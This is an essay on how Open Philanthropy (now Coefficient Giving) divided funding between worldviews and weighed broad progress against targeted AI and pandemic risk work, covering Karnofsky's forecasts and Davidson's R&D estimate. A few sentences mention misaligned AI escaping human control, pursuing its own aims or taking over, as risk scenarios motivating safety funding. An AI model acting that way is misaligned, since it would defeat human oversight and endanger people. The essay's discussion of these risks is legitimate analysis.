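# How Open Philanthropy weighed broad improvements against targeted work on AI and biological risks

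## The foundation and how it divided its money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had directed more than $4 billion to causes including malaria, factory farming, housing law, pandemics and advanced AI, and its staff had written at unusual length about how they chose among them. Much of that writing bears on whether donors who care most about the long-run future should fund general progress or work on specific dangers.

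Broad improvement raises general human capability, through economic growth, science or better policy for example, without aiming at one future event. One example is Open Philanthropy's funding of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for laws that let cities build more homes. Coefficient Giving (2025) credits its YIMBY grantees with leading the push for City of Yes in New York and SB 79 in California. Targeted work addresses one identified danger or event, such as an engineered pandemic or AI that escapes human control. The foundation began funding AI safety and security in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Cheaper housing helps people in almost any future, while the AI funding does most of its good if dangerous systems arrive and the research makes them less dangerous.

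### Origins and people

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, Tuna and Moskovitz came to GiveWell for advice in 2011 while launching their foundation, Good Ventures. Together they started GiveWell Labs, which could look into any cause, while GiveWell kept recommending evidence-backed global health charities. In 2013 the work began to expand to scientific research and to global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could kill a large share of humanity or disrupt the whole world. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated fully from GiveWell in 2017.

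Karnofsky shaped the foundation's thinking more than anyone. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) credits him with the idea of worldview diversification and with leading the foundation to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explains that he left because he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted no confusion about that, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company.

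Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. According to his Carnegie Endowment biography, he has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he joined the company in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of protocols for managing the risks of powerful models. These ties are relevant when weighing his arguments about AI. The two documents that set up the division of money date from 2016 and 2018, before Anthropic existed, though Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

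### The 2016 case for splitting the money

Open Philanthropy split its money among several worldviews and never ran a single calculation to rank broad improvement against targeted work. Karnofsky defined a worldview in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview usually mixes beliefs about facts, morality and method. He noted that caring about the distant future might make reducing catastrophic risks overwhelmingly important, or speeding up science, or using policy to improve how society works, so it did not by itself determine which cause to fund.

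He began with the strong case against splitting the money. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies buy cage-free eggs spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, or one hen-year for a cent. The campaigns are then 10,000 times better than bed nets for someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's, 100 times better for someone who values a human's year 100 times more, and worthless for someone who gives hens no moral weight. The two causes are roughly equal only within a narrow range of moral weights. So one worldview is probably far better than the rest, and a donor who wants to do the most expected good and can't go bankrupt by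 failing should apparently put all its money behind the worldview it thinks is best.

Karnofsky had two reasons for dividing the money between worldviews. He was deeply uncertain which worldview was right, since intelligent people knew the arguments for each and still rejected it, and he could imagine himself coming to accept any of several. He also expected diminishing returns. In a field such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, he thought, tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities, and ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much.

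A simple example shows why the second premise matters. There are ten worldviews, and a given sum yields one unit of good under each of nine and five units under the tenth. Spreading the money evenly, with one such sum for each worldview, produces fourteen units. Giving it all to the favourite produces ten, because ten times the money only doubles the five. On these numbers, concentrating the money does more good only if the favourite is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

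But many people who favour the long-run future think work on it does thousands or millions of times as much good, and Karnofsky conceded that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He replied that the plausible worldviews seemed to him roughly comparable once he allowed for doubt about his whole way of calculating expected value, though he said he found this hard to model formally. The expected-value argument will therefore do little to persuade a reader who doesn't share his intuition, at least about the long-run future.

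A separate argument does not require a common scale. Suppose people with different values met before any of them knew who would end up rich. They might agree that whoever did would put some money into each person's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. Under Karnofsky's rough numbers, the rich person's favourite cause would achieve about half of what it could have without the agreement, but each person's causes would do far better if someone else became rich. He called this reasoning behind a "veil of ignorance", borrowing loosely from the philosopher John Rawls.

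The last main argument was about keeping options open. A foundation with experienced staff in many fields can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best, and it can advise donors whose best guess differs from its own. This is a practical reason to build expertise in several fields, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend on each.

### The buckets of 2018

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published an update that turned the general idea into a tentative plan based on three main worldviews. On the longtermist view, a grant's value depends on how much it raises the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. On the near-termist, human-centric view, it depends on how much the grant improves human lives over a shorter period, for instance through benefits that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. The near-termist, animal-inclusive view uses the same short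 period, but animals also have significant moral weight. Longtermists also disagree about how much animals matter, but the foundation thought that progress towards an enlightened and robust civilisation would be a good enough measure for both sides.

The obvious approach, converting everything into one unit and funding whatever scored best, would direct nearly all the money to one worldview, probably the longtermist one. For animals, this approach means multiplying probabilities by moral weights. A donor who sees a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% of a human, and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing, would give a chicken 0.5% of a human's weight and prefer helping 300,000 chickens to helping 1,000 people. The long-run future would dominate the calculation even more. Karnofsky, who wrote the update, put the chance at easily over 10% that he would eventually change his mind and value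 preventing extinction at a trillion or more times what a count of present lives implies. Even a 10% chance of a trillionfold multiplier gives an expected multiplier of a hundred billion.

Open Philanthropy gave four reasons for refusing. The most fundamental is that the worldviews may share no unit of value. If value is measured in human lives, even a 10% chance that chickens matter gives them enough weight to draw a great deal of money. If it is measured in chicken lives, a human is worth either fewer than 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so a 10% chance of the astronomical figure decides the comparison in favour of humans. The result depends on the unit chosen, even though the facts about chickens and people are the same. The same problem arises in comparing a vast happy population that would otherwise never exist with a moderate number of people whose lives could go better.

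Using a common metric also begs the question against some near-termists. They argue in part that we should distrust radical conclusions that rest on speculation about the far future. An expected-value calculation built around a speculative number isn't a fair test of that argument, because it assumes the method they dispute. One might reply that any way of deciding has to assume some method, and the foundation admitted that it knew of none that would be fair to both sides.

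Open Philanthropy also had practical reasons not to spend everything on the long-run future. If it did, most of its impact would be impossible to observe, or would matter only in very unlikely circumstances. It would learn slowly, build no track record, and have less to offer donors who thought differently.

The fourth reason concerned outlier opportunities, which Open Philanthropy illustrated with invented figures. Suppose cage-free campaigns achieve the equivalent of five human life-years per dollar, after weighting for species, and the usual top charities achieve one per $500. Now someone finds a neglected treatment that would improve two million human life-years for $1 million, or two per dollar. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual human-focused grant, but a funder using a single metric would still reject it because cage-free campaigns achieve more per dollar. Open Philanthropy thought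 there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway, and suspected that the first dollars spent under any worldview might often be outliers of this kind.

The alternative was to divide the money into buckets, each with its own standard for grants and its own test of whether to spend now or save. Open Philanthropy called the simplest version, an equal split, "blunt and unprincipled". It wanted each worldview's share to reflect how plausible the worldview seemed and how much was at stake if it were true. It also imagined the worldviews making a deal in which, for example, the longtermist bucket would grow if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out to be high and shrink if it turned out to be low. Staff would write down their preferred allocations and argue over the differences, but the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

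In 2018 the foundation described how it intended to divide its money, but warned that these intentions could easily change. Longtermist buckets would together probably receive at least 50% of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need on the basis of plain reasoning without exotic claims. In practice, this meant following GiveWell's recommendations. The board worried that without this giving the foundation might deceive itself about its more ambitious bets. Farm animal welfare would keep a substantial share, though the foundation didn't say how large.

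Open Philanthropy planned to give policy and scientific research at least $50 million a year each for about five years, partly for practical reasons. A serious science programme attracts good scientific advisers and helps staff learn to recognise promising research, which is useful under every worldview. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some of the work would not be the best choice under any worldview if judged only by its direct effects. Broad improvement therefore had protected funding that did not depend on showing it was the best way to improve the long-run future. The two sums are a poor measure of that funding, however, because the policy money included criminal justice reform and some of the science money went to research on pandemics, which is targeted work.

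The longtermist bucket could also fund broad work. Open Philanthropy's list of possible uses included promoting peace between major military powers, improving decisions about new technologies, and helping governments and democracies function better. It believed that reducing global catastrophic risks was among the most promising work by the longtermist standard, but this was a judgement about which grants would do best, and it could revise that judgement under the bucket's rules.

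### Berger's defence and the quarrel over the categories

The division became part of the management structure in 2021, when Alexander Berger joined Karnofsky as co-chief executive. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and the effort to bring more people into work on the long-run future. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, under the new name Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW). In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky explained that the term "near-termism" had given the false impression that this side did not value future generations. The GHW team gave more weight to evidence and track record, and expected recognisable results within about ten years. It judged grants by gains in health and wellbeing, while the longtermist team judged them by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future.

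Berger's case for GHW starts with the point that donors can save many lives, change harmful policies, and see along the way whether the work is succeeding. Funding for cage-free campaigns grew more than tenfold because early victories showed that the tactic worked. In biosecurity, a funder may learn that hospitals have adopted a new method for detecting pathogens, but nobody can observe whether the background risk of extinction has fallen. Berger added in 2021 that the longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it had too few good places to put the money.

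Berger thought the large bets on AI and engineered pandemics were right, and he did not oppose longtermism. He had doubts about broader efforts to improve something like society's judgement or international stability for the sake of the distant future. It is hard to know what to measure in such work, and its effects are uncertain. A government that gets better at forecasting its rivals' behaviour may blunder into fewer wars, or it may feel safe enough to start one. Berger argued that if a donor is not going to work on AI or pandemics, there is at least as good a case that making people healthier and richer will help the long run, and we know how to do it.

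This judgement about tractability comes with no data on the rival options, and Berger was not even confident that faster growth is good for the distant future. But the judgement weakens the case for the broad work that the 2018 plan had left room for in the longtermist bucket. A donor who accepts it will fund work on specific dangers for the sake of the distant future, and will fund growth and science to help people in the coming decades.

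Some members of the effective altruism movement, which seeks the ways of doing the most good and has close ties to the foundation, have objected that the chosen worldviews do not justify the actual split, particularly the near-termist, human-centric bucket. Given the arithmetic about hens, a donor who looks only at the next few decades will favour animals over poor people unless animals count for almost nothing, while a donor who takes the long view will favour work on catastrophic risks. Large grants to global health then seem to require discounting both animals and the future, and the objectors find neither discount convincing. They would prefer to sort causes into the relief of suffering, dependable growth in human capacity, and long shots with enormous stakes. Global health would belong with dependable growth, because healthy people work, invent and raise healthy children, and it would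 have to compete there with science and economic policy.

When spending from a bucket for human capacity, the foundation might well favor saving people in rich countries, who produce more, and might spend more on schools than on infant survival. The proposal's supporters answer that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that the difference in output may not matter. Even if they are right, most people who give to global health do so because they think a child's life is worth saving for its own sake, and the proposal treats that as a side benefit.

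Berger replied that he trusted philosophical argument less than his critics did. He thought it was a sound compromise, even without a rigorous proof, to avoid allocating all the money on the basis of one line of reasoning. He also wanted few buckets, since a foundation that creates one for every disagreement ends up copying the world's existing distribution of giving. The objection does apply to the 2018 labels, and the renaming three years later was a partial concession, because by then the stated difference between the two sides was mainly in evidence and method. The shares are harder to defend, because Open Philanthropy chose its 50% and its 10% by judgement, and people who accept every argument for diversifying could still have chosen quite different numbers.

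Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) lists allocating resources across multiple worldviews among the things that stayed the same when Open Philanthropy changed its name. Its programmes, however, have become funds that outside donors can join. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that donors other than herself and Moskovitz supplied over $200 million in 2025. A donor to the Abundance & Growth Fund, which started that year with $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress, chooses broad improvement directly, without needing a view on how to divide a fortune between worldviews.

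## Why Karnofsky came to favour work on specific dangers

The buckets set aside a share of the money for the longtermist view but did not settle how to spend it. In 2013 and 2014, Karnofsky argued that general progress might be a better choice than work on specific dangers, even by the longtermist standard. By 2021, he thought that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would probably arrive within the century, and that preparing for it was a badly neglected way to do good.

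### The early case for general progress

In *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*, Karnofsky (2013) argued that somewhat faster development probably makes the world safer. Richer and more capable societies cope better with asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and do little to make these disasters more likely. Technology does create other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but it also creates the defences, and Karnofsky focused on the time between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone will be able to design a deadly virus 30 years from now and that good defences will take 50 years. That leaves 20 dangerous years, or ten if everything moves twice as fast. He also thought that much of the total risk came from dangers nobody had yet imagined, which are hard to prepare for except by becoming more capable in general.

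Karnofsky allowed an exception for cases where people identify a danger before the technology for it exists and have a promising plan that takes time to carry out. Slower development could then be safer. In 2013 he knew of no compelling example. Much of his later change of mind was deciding that AI was one, or that it met at least the first condition, since people saw the danger early but had no agreed plan.

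The following January he debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records their disagreement about the route to a very good future. Karnofsky described a curve of living standards and human control over the environment, flat for most of history and then rising steeply. He thought the main thing was to keep it rising, and he counted stagnation among the global catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky described a fork. On one branch business continues as usual, and on the other something strange happens, such as an AI that improves itself. He said the people most worried about extinction expected both the disasters and the triumphs to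 come by the strange branch. If they are right, keeping the curve rising matters much less to how the future turns out.

That July, Karnofsky (2014) accepted in *The Moral Value of the Far Future* that most of the good a donor does may go to future generations, but he denied that this made preventing catastrophes the obvious priority. He was answering people who cited *Astronomical Waste*, an essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that so many people could live if humanity settles space that the mere possibility outweighs every other moral consideration. Karnofsky saw no obvious flaw in this argument but would not let speculation determine his giving. He also pointed out that Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so even a donor whose goal was to minimise existential risk might fund general progress.

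One of his four arguments for doing solid, visible good instead was that the people who did most for later generations, from the developers of the steam engine to the many who made small contributions to growth, had mostly taken good opportunities in front of them. He knew of few great benefits that came from acting on theories about the far future. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because far more people have built and traded than have tried to plan for later centuries. Builders and traders would therefore account for most of the successes even if planning worked better per attempt.

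Karnofsky also thought that civilisation had provided for the far future better than any individual mind had, which suggested that a donor should do its own part unusually well rather than give money wherever a shaky estimate pointed. That advice is sensible when mistakes show up early enough to correct, but it is less helpful for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Tangible work also teaches people things. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had suggested that the greatest benefit of giving to GiveWell's top charities may have been to raise GiveWell's own profile, influence and ability to learn. Karnofsky replied that this would not be luck, because organisations that do something well tend to grow and improve. Open Philanthropy's own origins are some evidence for this. The last argument was the one from 2013, that general empowerment itself protects against catastrophe.

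Karnofsky called reducing catastrophic risk promising, and said that people who deeply understood a long-shot project should pursue it. But he thought that funding science might matter far more to the distant future, especially if the risks turned out to be minor or science turned out to be the key to reducing them.

### What changed between 2014 and 2018

Two of those four arguments had weakened by 2016, when Karnofsky wrote Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had long assumed that a topic as important as dangerous AI must have experts, and that if they ignored MIRI they probably had good reasons. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that most of their colleagues had not thought about the problem. He expected them to ignore or pan Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but it drew a good deal of praise, and the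 AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

He also came to think that good results needed less feedback than he had supposed. A scan of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy found many that had gone largely to plan without much trial and error. Bell Labs and DARPA, the American defence research agency, had produced great value by pursuing distant goals with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple principles to support for women's equality and the abolition of slavery. Karnofsky admitted that he had kept no careful record of this reading, and prescient philosophers are easy to find if one looks for them. But his original view that feedback was necessary was fairly extreme, and a few good counterexamples are enough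 to refute it. He still thought that a person who cares about future generations could rationally give to GiveWell's top charities.

In the 2018 update that introduced the buckets, Karnofsky gave his reasons for putting substantially more weight on the long-run future. The people he considered most thoughtful about applying the principles of effective altruism disproportionately favoured doing so. He had also come to think there was easily over a 10% chance that civilisation, if it survived the next few hundred years, could become enormous, overwhelmingly good and much harder to destroy. His doubts about the value of creating future people had weakened. He also now believed that there was important, neglected and tractable work to do for the long run, mostly in reducing global catastrophic risks.

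Only the last reason favours targeted work. The hope of a safer future civilisation can support either side. In 2013 Karnofsky had used it to argue for getting there faster, but it is equally a reason to avoid dying on the way. His case therefore depended heavily on his judgement about where the tractable work lay, and he gave no comparison of projects in the update to support that judgement. He did concede that speculation about the distant future seemed, or was at least widely believed, to have a very poor record.

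### The 2021 argument

Karnofsky set out the fuller case in 2021 in "The Most Important Century", a series on his blog, Cold Takes. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explained that the longtermist team had already been making very large decisions about money and talent based on this hypothesis, while the reasoning behind it was in conversations and stray documents that sceptics could not examine. To open the reasoning to scrutiny, Open Philanthropy had its own staff write long technical reports testing the hypothesis, which the team already believed. The series was meant to bring these reports together for ordinary readers.

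Taken together with his other posts of the time, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive this century.
2. Its arrival could go very well or very badly, and the result could last for an extremely long time.
3. People can foresee it well enough to prepare.
4. Faster general progress does not reliably make it go better, and may rush it.
5. Some actions would help whichever way the remaining uncertainties fall.

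### The forecasts

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, in August 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. The main supports he listed on Cold Takes included a survey of AI researchers, which implied about 20%, 50% and 70% for the same three years. They also included the "biological anchors" method, which Ajeya Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest human tasks, and when somebody could afford to do so. This method gave over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

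Neither the survey nor Cotra's method is very firm evidence. Some researchers in the survey answered a slightly different question and gave much later dates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still valued it as a rough guide. By design, another Open Philanthropy report used almost no information about AI beyond how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guesses at the chance of success were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, which are still high probabilities for an event of this size.

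Karnofsky thought that transformative AI, if developed, was at least 50% likely to lead soon to a world in which humans were no longer the main force. If that happened, he thought it at least 50% likely that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years. Multiplying these figures by his estimate of the chance that transformative AI would be developed this century gives at least one chance in six that this whole sequence begins this century. The replacement might be misaligned AI, which pursues aims of its own, or "digital people", conscious minds that run as software. A world of digital people could be free of disease and poverty, or it could give some people permanent, absolute power over others. The claim that the outcome would last is the most speculative part of the argument, but a catastrophe in which AI killed most people now alive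 would matter a great deal even if that claim were wrong.

The obvious objection is that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the starting odds for each are between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, whereas Karnofsky was claiming 15% to 30% for this one. He answered that people alive now are very early if civilisation has billions of years ahead of it. If there is a 10% chance that it starts spreading through the galaxy within the next 100 centuries, then each of those centuries has about a one in a thousand chance of being when the spread begins. By his own reckoning, the evidence about AI then had to raise the odds roughly a hundredfold.

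Karnofsky argued in *This Can't Go On* that the present is unusual by working out where ordinary growth leads. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth must therefore stop, collapse, or accelerate and reach its limits sooner. Some readers objected that people can create ever more value from the same materials, and Karnofsky responded in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*.

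Even if he is right that the number of atoms limits growth, growth could continue at its current rate for another 8,000 years, so the calculation gives almost no indication of when it will end. For that he relied on a feedback loop. For most of history, more resources meant more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. The loop broke about two centuries ago, when richer societies stopped having more children, and AI that can do research would restore it. This makes an explosion of growth plausible if such AI arrives, but the forecasts are still needed to estimate when that will be.

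Critics say the series lacks rigour. They object that Karnofsky never gives a test for whether one century is more important than another, and that he introduces probabilities as he goes along. They also argue that his repeated emphasis on how wild the thesis is makes readers less sceptical without answering their doubts, and that each vivid detail makes the story more persuasive but less likely to be true. His defenders reply that these are blog posts and that the evidence is in the technical reports. The critics are right about the title's claim that this century is the most important, and Karnofsky himself said that the general idea would survive if the title turned out to be wrong. But a grantmaker only needs to know whether AI might be decisive within a few decades and whether its money can help, and the series offers much less on the second question than on the first.

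### Rowing and steering

In the Cold Takes post *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Karnofsky compared the world to a ship to try to explain why people disagree about how to improve it. Rowing means advancing science, technology and growth, so that people can do more of whatever they want. Steering means anticipating future events and acting on them. He thought rowing had a good record over the last couple of hundred years, even if the best case for it was "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well".

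Karnofsky conceded that steering had an unimpressive track record, with communism as the embarrassing case. He could find hardly any clear examples of people who foresaw a particular development more than 10 or 20 years away and successfully did something about it. Others had suggested the ozone layer and the spread of nuclear weapons as candidates. He favoured steering anyway because he thought decisive events, such as climate change and advanced AI, had become easier to see coming. He added that today's forecasters are more rigorous than their predecessors and that few people were trying to steer.

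The written argument is weakest where it claims that the future has become easier to predict. Earlier planners also believed that they could see what was coming, and two examples don't establish that this has changed. Karnofsky's best reply would be that he needs to be right only about AI. Judging by the last five years, he was right to watch AI, though the dates he forecast now look too late.

Identifying an obstacle is also easier than overcoming it. Others in effective altruism have pointed out that Marx reasonably feared industrial workers would stay poor, but that his grand remedy led to disaster. Abolitionists and civil rights campaigners also saw what was wrong with their societies, and they did better with narrow, concrete aims. People guided by a large theory may ignore signs that they are doing harm, or misjudge how much others are already doing about the problem. On this reasoning,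 preparing for pandemics is safer than trying to guide all of humanity through a long period of moral reflection, and opposing experiments that make viruses more dangerous is safer than trying to slow AI. The objection is compatible with targeted work but favours its more modest forms.

Karnofsky's wariness about speed can be reconciled with his earlier views, because in 2013 he was defending slightly or moderately faster development, while in 2021 he was worried about a dramatic acceleration. His old argument about the gap between dangers and defences works if both speed up together, but not if AI companies race ahead while the research and agreements that would make AI safe take as long as ever. That is a good reason not to speed up AI, but a much weaker reason to avoid funding cheaper housing or malaria research, and Karnofsky did not claim that such work does harm. For those causes, the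 argument shows at most that a longtermist could spend the money better elsewhere.

### Caution, competition and the limits of money

People who agree on preparing for AI may still want opposite policies. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* contrasts two frames. In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from haste, because misaligned AI takes over or rival powers with very advanced technology fight for control. The remedy is to build trust between countries and discourage investors from investing heavily in AI. In the competition frame, who develops powerful AI first matters most. That may mean speeding up AI in less authoritarian countries, or backing companies whose leaders seem wise.

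Karnofsky gave serious weight both to making AI safe and to the competition over who controls it, but he feared that people would overrate competition because it is more exciting, often lucrative, and lets them see themselves as the good guys. The importance of competition depends largely on how hard it is to make AI safe. An informal survey was sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Who controls AI matters more if the low estimates are right, but if the high ones are right, helping the favoured side move faster could be the worst thing a donor does.

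Karnofsky was close to Anthropic, one of the competing AI companies. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he thanks his wife, Daniela Amodei, for reading the earliest drafts, and names Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, as one of three people he got much of his thinking from. His preference for caution runs against the commercial interest of any AI company, but the idea of backing well-run companies does not.

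Faced with so much disagreement, Karnofsky looked for actions that would help under either frame. He listed technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, building a community of people who take the problem seriously, and helping governments and societies become "nicer", with more inclusive values and more thoughtful leaders. The last item is a broad improvement, since it aims at no single event, yet it appears in his case for targeted work. Better government would presumably help with pandemics and many other problems. Berger doubted that anyone could tell whether such efforts were working, and Karnofsky did not explain how a donor could tell.

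Karnofsky wrote that there was no easy way to turn money into better odds, and that even a trillion dollars sent to the right place would not let everyone relax about alignment. Too few people were paying attention, and those who were did not yet know what to do. In *Call to Vigilance*, he asked readers to take whatever robustly good steps they could find and otherwise put themselves in a position to act later. This is awkward for a foundation, because the argument makes AI look enormously important, but a grant is worth making only if it changes something, and the longtermist team was already underspending its budget.

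### What shorter timelines do to the argument

Many forecasts now give much earlier dates than they did in 2021. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt somewhat more confident in them. An automated coder is a lower bar than AI that can do all of science, so these dates are not directly comparable with Karnofsky's 2060. But Rosenfeld (2026), deputy director for catastrophic risks at the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, told friends and family in *A personal letter on transformative AI* that AI could transform the world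 in the coming years.

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, thinks the old forecasts did damage. He complains that as late as 2020 Open Philanthropy's thinking centred on Cotra's median of about 30 years, and that mistaken beliefs of this kind controlled the funding. The gap between forecasts is smaller in probabilities than in medians. If the technology arrives by 2036, someone who gave that a 40% chance will have done better than Karnofsky, who gave it a little over 10%, by a factor of up to four. Some of those who follow the field closely still find it plausible that artificial general intelligence will not arrive by then.

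If the short forecasts are right, the poor record of steering matters less, because that record concerns events more than 10 or 20 years away, and people routinely plan five years ahead. The case for AI safety also no longer depends on the longtermist view. A disaster in the 2030s would harm people already alive and fall well within the 50 years that the near-termist view counts, and the 2018 update had already said that work on a large enough risk could pass that test. Broad improvements would have much less effect on how AI arrives, since better institutions and a larger stock of scientists take decades to build. The same is true of some targeted work, such as training new researchers from scratch.

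If the technology arrives closer to 2060 or later, more of the 2014 argument applies again. Growth and better government would have time to change who builds the technology and how carefully they do it, and a plan made today would have to remain useful through decades of unexpected changes.

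## What faster science and growth were estimated to be worth

Karnofsky argued for targeted work without estimating what a donor gives up by not funding general progress. Some people think general progress is the most valuable thing a donor could fund. In *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who want the distant future to go well should above all maximize sustainable economic growth, mainly because growth compounds. After a century, an economy that grows 2% a year is seven times its original size, and one that grows 3% is nineteen times. Many people in progress studies, a movement that tries to understand and speed up the progress of civilisation, hold a similar view, and some of them would make better institutions for innovation the world's top priority.

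Tom Davidson tested this view in a 2022 report for Open Philanthropy by estimating the value of extra spending on research and development (R&D). He did this so that the GHW team could compare R&D with giving cash to the poor or funding public health.

### How Davidson reached 45X

Davidson assumed that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. Under this assumption, raising one person's income by 10% does the same good whether they earn $500 or $50,000 a year, and about as much good as raising 1,000 people's incomes by 0.01% each.

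He began with a toy example. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on R&D, and productivity grows by 1% a year. Spending another $20 billion, or 1% more, would raise productivity growth to 1.01% for one year and everyone's income by 0.01% from then on. If 8 billion people benefit for 50 years, that does as much good as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10% for one year. Giving the $20 billion away as cash would do the same amount of good, because $50 raises the income of someone living on $500 a year by 10%, and $20 billion pays for 400 million such gifts.

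Davidson then made the example more realistic, and three of his changes are simple multipliers. He guessed that only 70% of productivity gains at the technological frontier eventually reach the world as a whole, since American farm research, for example, may be useless in other climates. He attributed only 40% of productivity growth to R&D, because some comes from people moving into work that suits them better and some from innovation that firms don't count as R&D. He also multiplied by 1.5, because more productive workers make more machines, which raise incomes further. The product of the three multipliers is 0.42.

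The other changes almost cancel out. Davidson counted benefits far beyond 50 years, discounting them by only 0.2% a year for the chance that a disaster such as extinction cuts them off, and he used projections in which the population rises to 11 billion. Those choices raise his estimate, but he lowered it by assuming that an extra dollar achieves 75% as much as the average one, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work, and that ideas keep getting harder to find. Each time productivity doubles, the next 1% gain takes about five times as much research. Extra research therefore produces a smaller percentage gain as research accumulates. One more researcher-year adds 1% to a stock of 100, but only 0.1% to a stock of 1,000.

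After all this, $20 billion of R&D does as much good as raising 180 million incomes by 10% for a year. Open Philanthropy measures grants in multiples of 1X, the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On this scale, a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year is worth 100X, and a dollar spent on R&D is worth 45X. The GHW team's tentative bar was 1000X, so R&D fell short by a factor of about 22.

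The estimate may be too low. Economists who study data on firms, industries and countries usually find that an extra dollar of R&D raises output by 30 to 130 cents, while Davidson's assumptions imply 13 cents. He suspected that those studies overstate the effect, but the comparison also made him more inclined to credit R&D with a larger share of frontier productivity growth. If R&D caused all of that growth and researchers never duplicated each other's work, his figure would rise from 13 cents to 43. Raising his main result by the same factor, about 3.3, would still leave R&D at roughly 150X.

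Davidson differed from Cowen mainly over whether growth can speed up permanently. Cowen argues that even a modest chance of this should count for a lot. Davidson replied that if ideas keep getting harder to find, devoting a larger share of the economy to research speeds up growth only temporarily. Finding an idea takes about 41 times as much research as it did in 1930. Some people in progress studies suspect that scientific institutions have got worse, rather than that ideas have become harder to find. If worse institutions explained the whole increase, restoring the old ones would make productivity grow by about 40% a year, which Davidson found hard to believe. Even in scenarios where ideas stop getting harder to find, or the population never stops growing, he found that R&D was worth at most about seven times his main estimate, or a third of the bar.

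He did think the growth-first view might once have been right. By his rough calculation, a year of one researcher's work did about 100 times as much good in 1800 as it does now, because so few people did research then and their successes persuaded others to take it up. The large benefits of past science are therefore a poor guide to how much good additional funding would do now.

### Why advocacy might pass the bar

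A donor can also change how other people spend their research money, or who gets to do research. For example, Davidson thought that campaigning for more skilled-worker visas could speed up research more cheaply than funding it directly, and he expected some opportunities of this kind to meet the bar.

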